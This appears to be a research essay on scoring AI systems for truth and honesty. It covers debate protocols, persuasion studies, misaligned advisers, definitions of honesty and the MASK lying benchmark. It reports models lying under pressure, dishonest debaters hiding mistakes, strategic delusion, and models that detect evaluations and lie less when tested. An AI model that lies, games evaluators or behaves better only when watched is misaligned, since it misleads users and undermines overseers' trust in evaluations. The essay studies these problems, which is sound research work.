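Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* what happened when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the new rules let the opponent question an earlier saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

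Like forecasters competing for a single prize, debaters who only want to win have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule instead of their chance of winning.

They could not fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but there is no known fast way to find out which range contains a factor. Alice doesn't know either. Whichever range Bob challenges, Alice can split it again, and Bob will probably end up challenging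 a claim that is true.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater chooses a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. They argue for that claim, then build on it. After many steps, a wrong answer rests on many plausible claims, and nobody knows which of them are false.

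An honest argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden mistake. If one argument has 1,000 correct steps and another has one mistake in 1,000 steps, checking a random step will reveal the difference only one time in a thousand. In both cases one debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the other says there isn't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish roughly what the debaters have the computing power to verify, which is far less than PSPACE.

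*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, which removes much of the advantage of a short debate.

### Making the other side find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the two debaters' jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to check. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction Alice named.

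Suppose Alice makes ten claims that must all be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance, and gives no chance to all ten being true together. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high also gives an expected gain of zero. So Bob no longer has to find the mistake, and Alice gains nothing by hiding it.

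Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do about this well against any dishonest prover, on average over the questions, using somewhat more computing power than the prover has. But Bob can also hurt honest provers by giving low probabilities to true claims. An honest prover is sure to come out ahead only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its claims has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

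For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice argues that most studies support it. Overturning this majority would take reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each step could be enough to guarantee an error somewhere. An honest prover can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument *d* levels deep, which is only 1/256 even when ρ is 4 and *d* is 3.

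The rules therefore reject some correct arguments to keep out obfuscated ones. This would be a bad way to judge long proofs, which a proof checker can handle instead, but it makes more sense for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The guarantees also assume that the person who checks the last small claim gets it right.

### Whether debate helps real judges

The early experiments usually gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive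 helped further. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from the judge recognising bad arguments.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges answered before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The researchers also tested AI judges, and the table shows those that began without an implanted belief.

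| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, but the other changes could be due to chance. Debate helped people, but their accuracy was still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The people who heard a single adviser started from a higher level than those who heard a debate, and the two groups ended only nine points apart.

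Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. The judge's score is the average of how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard the critic than when it heard only the first model defend itself, mostly because it rejected more wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic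 made no clear difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that letting the debaters answer each other worked no better than a single critique. This is a problem for the theory, which relies on a long exchange to narrow a disagreement down to something the judge can check.

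A judge can also respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick such as extra length, jargon or a logical fallacy. Among 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only the versions that had changed at least one AI model's verdict, so the tricks in an ordinary debate may be weaker.

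Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the four stories. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that lying is harder than arguing honestly. It suggests that honesty gives a model an advantage, though this favours the truth only when the model's beliefs are correct. Developers can also use the judge's verdicts as rewards in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate exploited an AI judge's weaknesses less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

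### Persuasive skill

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the policy issues and paid them to prepare. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

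AI's advantage seems to have come from how much text it produced. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Listeners could also hardly tell when a persuader was being inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

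These conversations make it doubtful that a judge can filter out false claims without help from an opponent, although they were not debates, since nobody challenged the persuader, and many policy questions have no agreed right answer. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. A judge who decides as soon as the debate ends therefore does so when the effect is strongest.

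A small gap in skill between debaters hardly changes how often the verdict is correct, but a large gap can change it considerably. Suppose that when debaters are equally skilled, the one who is right wins 70% of the time, or at odds of 7 to 3. If one debater has enough extra skill to double their odds of winning on either side, they win 82% of the time when right (14 to 3) and 46% of the time when wrong (6 to 7). If that debater is right half the time, the verdict is correct 68% of the time. If the extra skill instead multiplies their odds by ten, the verdict is correct only 57% of the time.

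A judge who knows about the gap in skill can allow for it. In the first case, the more skilled debater is 1.8 times as likely to win when right as when wrong, while the less skilled debater is about three times as likely to win when right. But an organiser who simply gives the prize to the winner doesn't allow for this difference.

It is better to remove the gap in skill between debaters, which is easy with AI because the organiser can have a model debate a copy of itself. Where people compete against AI, limiting words and speed would probably remove much of the gap. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, making both debaters more persuasive made verdicts more accurate. That works as long as skilled debaters can find stronger arguments for the true answer than for a false one. If judges respond mainly to the number of claims, neither of two equally skilled debaters will have an advantage,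 and the verdict will be weak evidence of who is right.

### Debaters who want the truth

In a model from *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), debates do not always go better when the participants care about the truth rather than winning.

Two debaters each start with random opinions on a few yes-or-no claims. With three claims, there are eight possible positions, one of which is true. The debaters take turns to offer arguments such as "*p*, therefore *q*", which rules out every position where *p* is true and *q* is false. Anyone whose position an argument rules out moves to the nearest one left. Each debater wants to end up with true beliefs but dislikes changing their mind:

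payoff = *w* × (true beliefs at the end) − (changes of mind).

The weight *w* is how much the debater cares about the truth. With *w* = 2, a debater who ends with three true beliefs after four changes of mind scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, which is worse than the 4 scored by keeping two true beliefs and never changing. With *w* = 5, changing is better, scoring 11 against 10.

Debaters find the truth fastest by making arguments that refute somebody's current position, including their own. But these arguments force people to change their minds, and each debater would prefer that the other do so. This can produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose less productive arguments and end up worse off.

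Handfield and colleagues found that a higher *w* sometimes leads to an equilibrium in which the debaters' beliefs are less accurate overall. Each debater chooses the best reply to the other's strategy, and when both care more about the truth, the new pair of best replies can be worse for the group. Bold arguments also become less useful when debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, because a long debate can then rule out the truth.

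Olsson defended truth as a goal partly because it motivates people, but the model suggests that motivation may not be enough when people inquire together. The model applies less directly to a contest with a judge, because those debaters only have to change the judge's mind, not their own. An organiser can therefore reward them for refuting each other.

### Advisers with their own interests

The debaters discussed so far wanted either to win or to hold true beliefs, but many real advisers care about what the listener does next. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a person can do well by consulting several advisers, none of whom shares that person's goals.

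Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 8. The system sponsored by A's maker adds 3 units for prescribing A, so it scores A at 9 and B at 8, ranking the worse drug first. The system sponsored by B's maker adds 3 units for prescribing B, so it scores A at 6 and B at 11. The average scores are 7.5 for A and 9.5 for B. Both are 1.5 above the patient's actual benefit, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

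The general condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' goals, plus a constant, comes close to the user's goal, even if no single adviser's goal does. In mathematical terms, the user's goal lies approximately in the convex hull of the advisers' goals.

Collina and colleagues prove three results under this condition. First, if one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action, the user does about as well in every equilibrium among the misaligned advisers. Second, a similar result holds for a user who doesn't act strategically, reports their expectations truthfully, and usually but not always picks the best action, provided that an aligned adviser could teach the user roughly how good each action is. In the third result, which is the closest to a competition, the user tests all the advisers and uses only the one that gives the best results on average. In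 equilibrium, the user does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser, and the proof needs no further assumptions about how the advisers' information relates to the question.

To see why the third result holds, suppose the user were doing much worse at equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned adviser. Switching to aligned advice would then raise the weighted combination of the advisers' goals, because that combination tracks the user's own goal. At least one adviser would therefore prefer the outcome of aligned advice. That adviser could offer it, and the user would choose it. But at equilibrium no adviser can gain by changing its advice, so the user can't be doing much worse.

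The condition fails when all the advisers are biased in the same direction. Suppose exercise would do the patient 9 units of good, more than either drug. Neither company earns anything from exercise, so exercise scores 9 in the average and drug B scores 9.5. No other weighted average removes the bonus for drugs. Adding more drug companies would not help either, but adding an adviser sponsored by a gym might.

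Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds by giving a language model up to 100 rewordings of one set of instructions and having each version judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination came substantially closer to the original version's judgments than any single rewording. The results were similar for film ratings and opinion polls. But the rewordings differ more or less at random, which isn't true of companies that all profit from selling drugs.

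The results also assume that advisers fix their way of answering in advance and that the user knows how each one answers. In the version where the user picks one adviser, the user must be able to work out how well each one's advice turns out on average. A doctor can estimate this from past patients whose outcomes are known, but there would be no such record for questions that never get an answer.

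## Measuring honesty instead of truth

Nobody can yet check an estimate of how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years, but the forecaster knows whether they believe it. An organiser who can't score the truth could therefore score honesty, and give the prize to whoever most reliably says what they believe. That seems fair to the contestants, because anyone can be honest. Evans and colleagues think it may even be possible to build AI systems that are completely honest, whereas it is extremely hard for any system to make many statements without ever being wrong.

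The drawback is that the organiser now has to know what the contestants believe. The organiser can check whether the air was still by looking for wind, but has no such way to check what Ada believes. Proper scoring rules and the truth serum avoid this problem by giving contestants a reason to be honest, without finding out whether they are. But a proper score requires an outcome, the truth serum requires many respondents, and neither shows whether someone stays honest when a lie would benefit them. To find that out, the organiser has to compare what contestants say with what they believe.

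### The case for truthfulness

Evans and colleagues argue against relying on honesty alone as a standard for AI systems, partly because honesty is hard to check. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could tell what it believes. When many systems work together, it may be unclear whose beliefs count. Similarly, if a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false, we might say that the company lied even though the spokesperson didn't.

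A scorer who could read beliefs perfectly would still face what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Suppose a sales system sells more by saying that a product is safe, and is penalized whenever it says something it doesn't believe. It can keep the sales and avoid the penalty by coming to believe that the product is safe. Training could produce such a belief by accident, or a developer could induce it on purpose. An honesty standard also excuses a system that says something false because it formed its beliefs carelessly.

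Evans and colleagues therefore want to penalise negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. The scorer has to consider what information the system had and how well current AI understands the subject, but not what the system believed or why it made the statement.

The truthfulness standard doesn't quite test truth either. Ada had no reason to doubt the jammed dial, so her false answer was not negligent. Cleo got the true answer from a dream, but a judge who trusted the dial would mark it as a negligent falsehood. On questions that nobody can settle, the standard seems to become a test of justification, which Rorty could have accepted.

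### Honesty as having no stake

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends honesty in an unusual sense of the word. It proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in the results. The system's answers count as honest if they are calibrated and depend only on its starting assumptions, its design and its data, not on the effects those answers would have. The system can still be wrong, for example if it has too little data.

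The training data would keep "someone said that the dial works" separate from "the dial works", so that the system treats people's claims as evidence instead of learning to repeat them. Because training would never reward an answer for its effects, the system would have no incentive to acquire convenient beliefs. If developers can build such a system, it would be a good answer to the worry about strategic delusion. The paper argues for the design mathematically and sets requirements for sorting the data, but gives no finished algorithm for sorting it. The ideal probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so a scorer couldn't simply compare the answers with them and would have to inspect the training too.

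### Honesty as a reason for trust

The philosopher N. G. Laskowski defends honesty by defining it more demandingly. MINT's *Book Chapter*, a summary of his 2025 chapter "Honest AI", describes his theory that honesty means vindicating people's expectations. His related work with Nathan Howard defines acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow", in the words of the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026). On this view, a chatbot can be dishonest while saying something true, for example by giving dangerous information to someone in a crisis, because human norms forbid doing so. Laskowski also argues that an honest AI system would be aligned, meaning that it would act on the right human values.

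In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) also connect honesty with trust but define it differently. On their definition, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, and dishonest insofar as it gives reasons for distrust. They think Howard and Laskowski's version leaves out honesty that goes beyond what anyone is entitled to expect. For example, the footballer Robbie Fowler told a referee that a penalty in his favour was a mistake. He would have broken no rule by keeping quiet, and speaking up gave people new reasons to trust him.

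Their best example of the difference from truthfulness comes from linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John, who recently started dating Mary, asks her whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Everything Mary said is true and she believes all of it, yet John now has a good reason not to trust her answers.

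Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading statements even when they are true, but think a standard covering them would be too vague to enforce. They suggest asking more questions instead, such as whether a trusted third party would call the last answer misleading. If Mary's answers must be true, John can find out about the date by asking directly, provided he thinks to ask and she doesn't decline to answer. An easier remedy for a competition organiser is to accept only "yes", "no" or a probability, so that Mary would have to admit to the date or lie about it.

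Bluffing in poker causes the opposite problem. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand means to deceive the others, and the bet would be dishonest if it were an assertion about the cards. But the players trust one another only to follow the rules of poker, which allow bluffing, so it is an honest move in the game. Stacking the deck is dishonest because it breaks those rules. A scorer therefore has to know what activity the players are engaged in. Andrew Landgraf chose his basketball predictions for their chance of a top-five finish. That was dishonest if the contest asked for his real forecasts, but more like a bluff if everyone understood that the aim was to finish high.

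### What a scorer would have to observe

The trust-based definition answers both of Evans and colleagues' objections to honesty, but it requires the scorer to find out much more. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a detective, Cooper, who wants to infiltrate a society of flat-earthers that uses a very accurate lie detector. Cooper takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat, and he passes the test. His statement that evening matches his belief, but the plan as a whole is dishonest because its purpose is to deceive. The lie detector can't detect this because Cooper is tested after he has taken the pill.

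Carelessness also counts as dishonesty on their account, and how careful a speaker has to be depends on the listener. Suppose Norma reads the weather report and concludes that it won't rain. She can honestly say so to someone who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. But Bob is planning a dangerous hike that he shouldn't attempt in the rain, and Norma knows he wouldn't want to rely on a belief as fallible as hers. To be fully honest with Bob, she has to say how unsure she is. A scorer who has only a transcript of Norma's words and a perfect record of her beliefs can't tell whether she was honest enough.

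Here is what each definition would require, with its verdict on Mary:

| Standard | What the scorer has to observe | Mary's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negligent falsehoods | How likely the statement was to be false, and what a speaker could have worked out | Passes |
| Saying what one believes | The speaker's belief | Passes |
| Calibrated answers with no stake in the result | How developers trained the system, and what its data support | Impossible if the answer must be a probability |
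| Following the rules one is entrusted to follow | The rules of the activity, and whether the speaker is to blame for breaking them | Probably fails |
| Giving reasons for trust | The purpose of the exchange, the listener's needs and the speaker's wider plan | Fails |

The richer definitions match ordinary judgments about Mary better, but two careful scorers could easily disagree about the purpose of a conversation. A biology teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately is not dishonest as a teacher, though she would be if she said the same things to a friend who asked what she thought. Nobody has settled which role a chatbot occupies, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues admit that agreeing on a conversation's purpose is a particular problem with AI systems, which people use as friends, doctors, legal advisers and research assistants, sometimes within one conversation.

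They also reject Laskowski's conclusion that honest AI would be aligned, since it can be right to lie to a murderer who asks where someone is hiding. And they think Bengio and colleagues shouldn't call their system honest, because people can rely on a tool but it only makes sense to trust a person. This last dispute matters little to a scorer, who can test the system's calibration whether or not the system is called honest.

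Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, argues against the view that honesty concerns only the facts as the speaker sees them. If Dougherty is right, a scorer who never checks statements against the facts misses part of honesty.

### How MASK counts lies

*The MASK Benchmark* uses the second definition in the table. It has 1,500 scenarios, each built around a claim whose truth the researchers know. For most of them, the test works like this:

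1. The researchers put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. In an example from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the model has to act as an Apple customer service representative and protect the company's image. A customer demands a yes-or-no answer on whether outside investigators have linked Apple to forced labour.
2. They ask the model about the same claim without the pressure, telling it only to be a helpful assistant. They ask three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
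3. A second model, acting as judge, works out which answer each reply gives. A reply such as "some people say so" counts as no answer.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief, and records a lie if they differ.

Most definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive. The researchers built a motive into the scenarios and didn't check for the intention separately. They also chose not to count evasion or silence as lying, so Mary would pass.

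The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of scenarios in which the model lied. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60). In the original results, every model gave a clearly honest answer in fewer than half of the scenarios.

The researchers checked their labels in two ways. They labeled 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. This is encouraging, though it relies on self-reports from a model that had often just been labeled as lying.

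### Honest, evasive or ignorant

In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter objected that the honesty score also gives models credit for evading and for having no belief. The published results below, for models from early 2025 or before, show how much this matters. The last column, calculated from the two before it, leaves out every scenario where the model evaded or had no belief.

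| Model | Honesty score | Clearly honest | Lied | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86.9% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.0% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the best honesty score of all the models tested, mostly because it seldom had a belief to contradict. It held the correct belief only 23% of the time, and it ranks last of these five on clearly honest answers. Evans and colleagues had warned that a system with no beliefs that says nothing is perfectly honest, so developers have to aim for usefulness as well. The organiser must also decide how much to reward a contestant for abstaining.

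The researchers considered whether small models' ignorance explained the negative correlation between honesty and model size. When they left out the scenarios where a model had no belief, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative. When they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the correlation disappeared. They concluded that they could be confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse. This more cautious conclusion covers only models of that period.

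Another criticism is that MASK checks each reply for a lie about only one claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models under pressure often lie about something else or deceive in some other way. When a judge model read whole transcripts, it frequently found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this is less serious when people use MASK to compare models, because the differences between them will probably still show. That seems right for large differences, but whether small ones show depends on whether the models avoid the question equally often, and they don't. In about half of the scenarios, Llama 3.1 405B was neither clearly honest nor lying, compared with less than a quarter for Grok 2.

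*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports MASK scores for newer models, with Kimi-K2.5 at 58, Gemma4-26B at 55, and GPT-5 higher. The models also played the impostor in a social deception game. Kimi won 66.7% of its games and Gemma 36.5%, despite their similar honesty scores. The paper does not claim that MASK predicts skill at deceiving, and there is little reason why it should. MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, not how well, and deceiving the other players in such a game is no more dishonest than bluffing in poker.

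Scale Labs turns MASK into a competition, with a public leaderboard based on 500 private scenarios. The leaderboard treats one model as better than another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share a rank. This is a sensible way to account for chance differences between scores, but it can't correct for a score that gives models credit for ignorance.

### Whether models have beliefs to measure

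Measuring honesty this way assumes that a language model has beliefs. MASK treats a model as believing whatever it says consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. There is some evidence that models do more than talk consistently. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept an internal representation of the board. Larger models can use a fact in new settings. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will direct a traveller to Paris if the traveller wants to reach the capital. Larger models also passed MASK's consistency checks more often.

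In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating a representation inside a model as a belief. The representation should be accurate on subjects the model knows about. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents "it is windy" as true represents "it is not windy" as false. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it when deciding what to say.

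MASK uses repeated and indirect questions to test coherence from the outside, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the belief. If training has taught a model to give the same false answer whenever anyone asks, under pressure or not, MASK would record that answer as the model's belief and mark the model as honest but inaccurate. *Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) argues more generally that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, so a definition of deception has to take internal mechanisms into account.

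A scorer with access to a model's internal states could try to read its beliefs directly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods that train a small program to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model believes a statement. The methods failed in very basic ways, for example on statements containing "not".

Changing a model's internal states has worked better than reading them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) recorded the activity inside a model on pairs of honest and dishonest prompts and found the main direction in which the two differed. The method pushed the model's activity in the honest direction while it answered, most strongly in the middle layers of the network. This raised the MASK honesty of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0. In six of seven small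 models, the method beat no steering and steering at a single layer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 53.6% to 81.2% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

Those two results are probably on different scales. The starting figure of 20.8 is close to the first model's original share of clearly honest answers (18.8%), while 53.6% is close to the second model's original honesty score (55.1%), which also counts evasions. If the second result does count evasions, some of that improvement could come from the model evading more questions. Steering also changes a model's answers without revealing its beliefs, which the researchers still had to establish by asking. To use steering, an organiser would need access to every contestant's internal workings, which companies that sell their models are unlikely to give.

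Bengio and colleagues would make their system state in words the hidden claims its predictions depend on, so that people can inspect them. They acknowledge that it might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. There is also an impossibility theorem about this problem.

An organiser who scores honesty therefore still has to measure truth. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's first condition, the organiser checks that a method really finds beliefs by trying it on subjects where the model's beliefs should be accurate and seeing whether the supposed beliefs are mostly true. The organiser needs questions with known answers for this check, and has to hope that the method works equally well on questions without them.

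### Contestants who suspect a test

A contestant that notices it is being tested can easily become more honest, but noticing alone can't make it more accurate. The MASK researchers tried to make their scenarios realistic, and avoided invented names such as "ABC Company" that might reveal that nobody would be deceived. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can now detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

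If a model lies less when it suspects a test, its honesty score could be badly misleading. Suppose it lies in 5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 40% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test scenarios, it will lie in 6.4% of them (0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 40%). If it suspects one in only 10% of its ordinary conversations, it will lie in 36.5% of those.

Hiding the test is difficult in a competition, because Carse's condition requires players to know and accept the rules before they start. They could still agree to unannounced checks, as athletes do with drug tests. The organiser would then have to mix the pressure scenarios into a model's ordinary work and make them realistic enough that the model couldn't recognise them.

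## What happens when competitors optimise the score

A model that lies less when it suspects a test can get a better honesty score without becoming more honest. When points are worth something, competitors find ways to raise many kinds of score without improving what those scores are meant to measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

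Competing on a score doesn't always make it a worse measure. Golfers have been trying to lower their scores for centuries, and the scores still pick out good golfers. A score becomes a worse measure when competitors can improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions, and five of the answers on the organiser's card are wrong. If there is no prize, people answer as well as they can, and those who know more score higher. But some contestants will study the organiser if the prize is large, perhaps by finding out which encyclopedia the answers came from. The score will still separate strong contestants from weak ones, but someone who knows all 100 true answers will score 95 and lose to someone who has worked out the whole card and scores 100.

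### Publishing in science

A contestant who studies the card may still know that it differs from the truth. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper effect, which he calls value capture. People start with values that are rich and hard to put into words. They then enter an institution that offers a simpler version, usually a number, which gradually replaces what they cared about. Nguyen worries about scores that people can't stop caring about afterwards. He doesn't object to points in games, where a player can want to win for an hour and then stop wanting it.

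Scientific publishing gives researchers good reasons to game a target, and may also change what they value. Many people become scientists because they want to find out how something works, but universities hire and promote them partly for publishing many papers in well-known journals. Journals have often preferred statistically significant results. A result usually counts as significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. A researcher who tests a worthless treatment on 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰), and can write up only the significant results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. Selective reporting probably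 explains only part of this gap, because a repeat can also fail by chance.

A researcher can knowingly game the target by reporting selectively, but can also come to believe that a significant result in a famous journal is the same thing as a discovery. The researcher is less likely to notice this second problem. It complicates Olsson's advice that universities keep quality as a goal alongside the indicators because that goal motivates staff. If Nguyen is right, the indicators can erode that motivation.

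Some journals now accept a study for its question and method, before anyone knows the result. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of these papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The difference is very large, though the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when they know a negative result won't count against them.

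### Why guessing pays

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, when they lack the information to answer a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary test scoring helps sustain this habit. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining can't raise a model's score, however unlikely its guess is to be right. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

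Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark answers from 1 to 10, and its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing made-up facts. Language models also mark answers in several of the other benchmarks, and may sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. One person's birthday doesn't help to predict another's, so if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but this would lower its score on most benchmarks.

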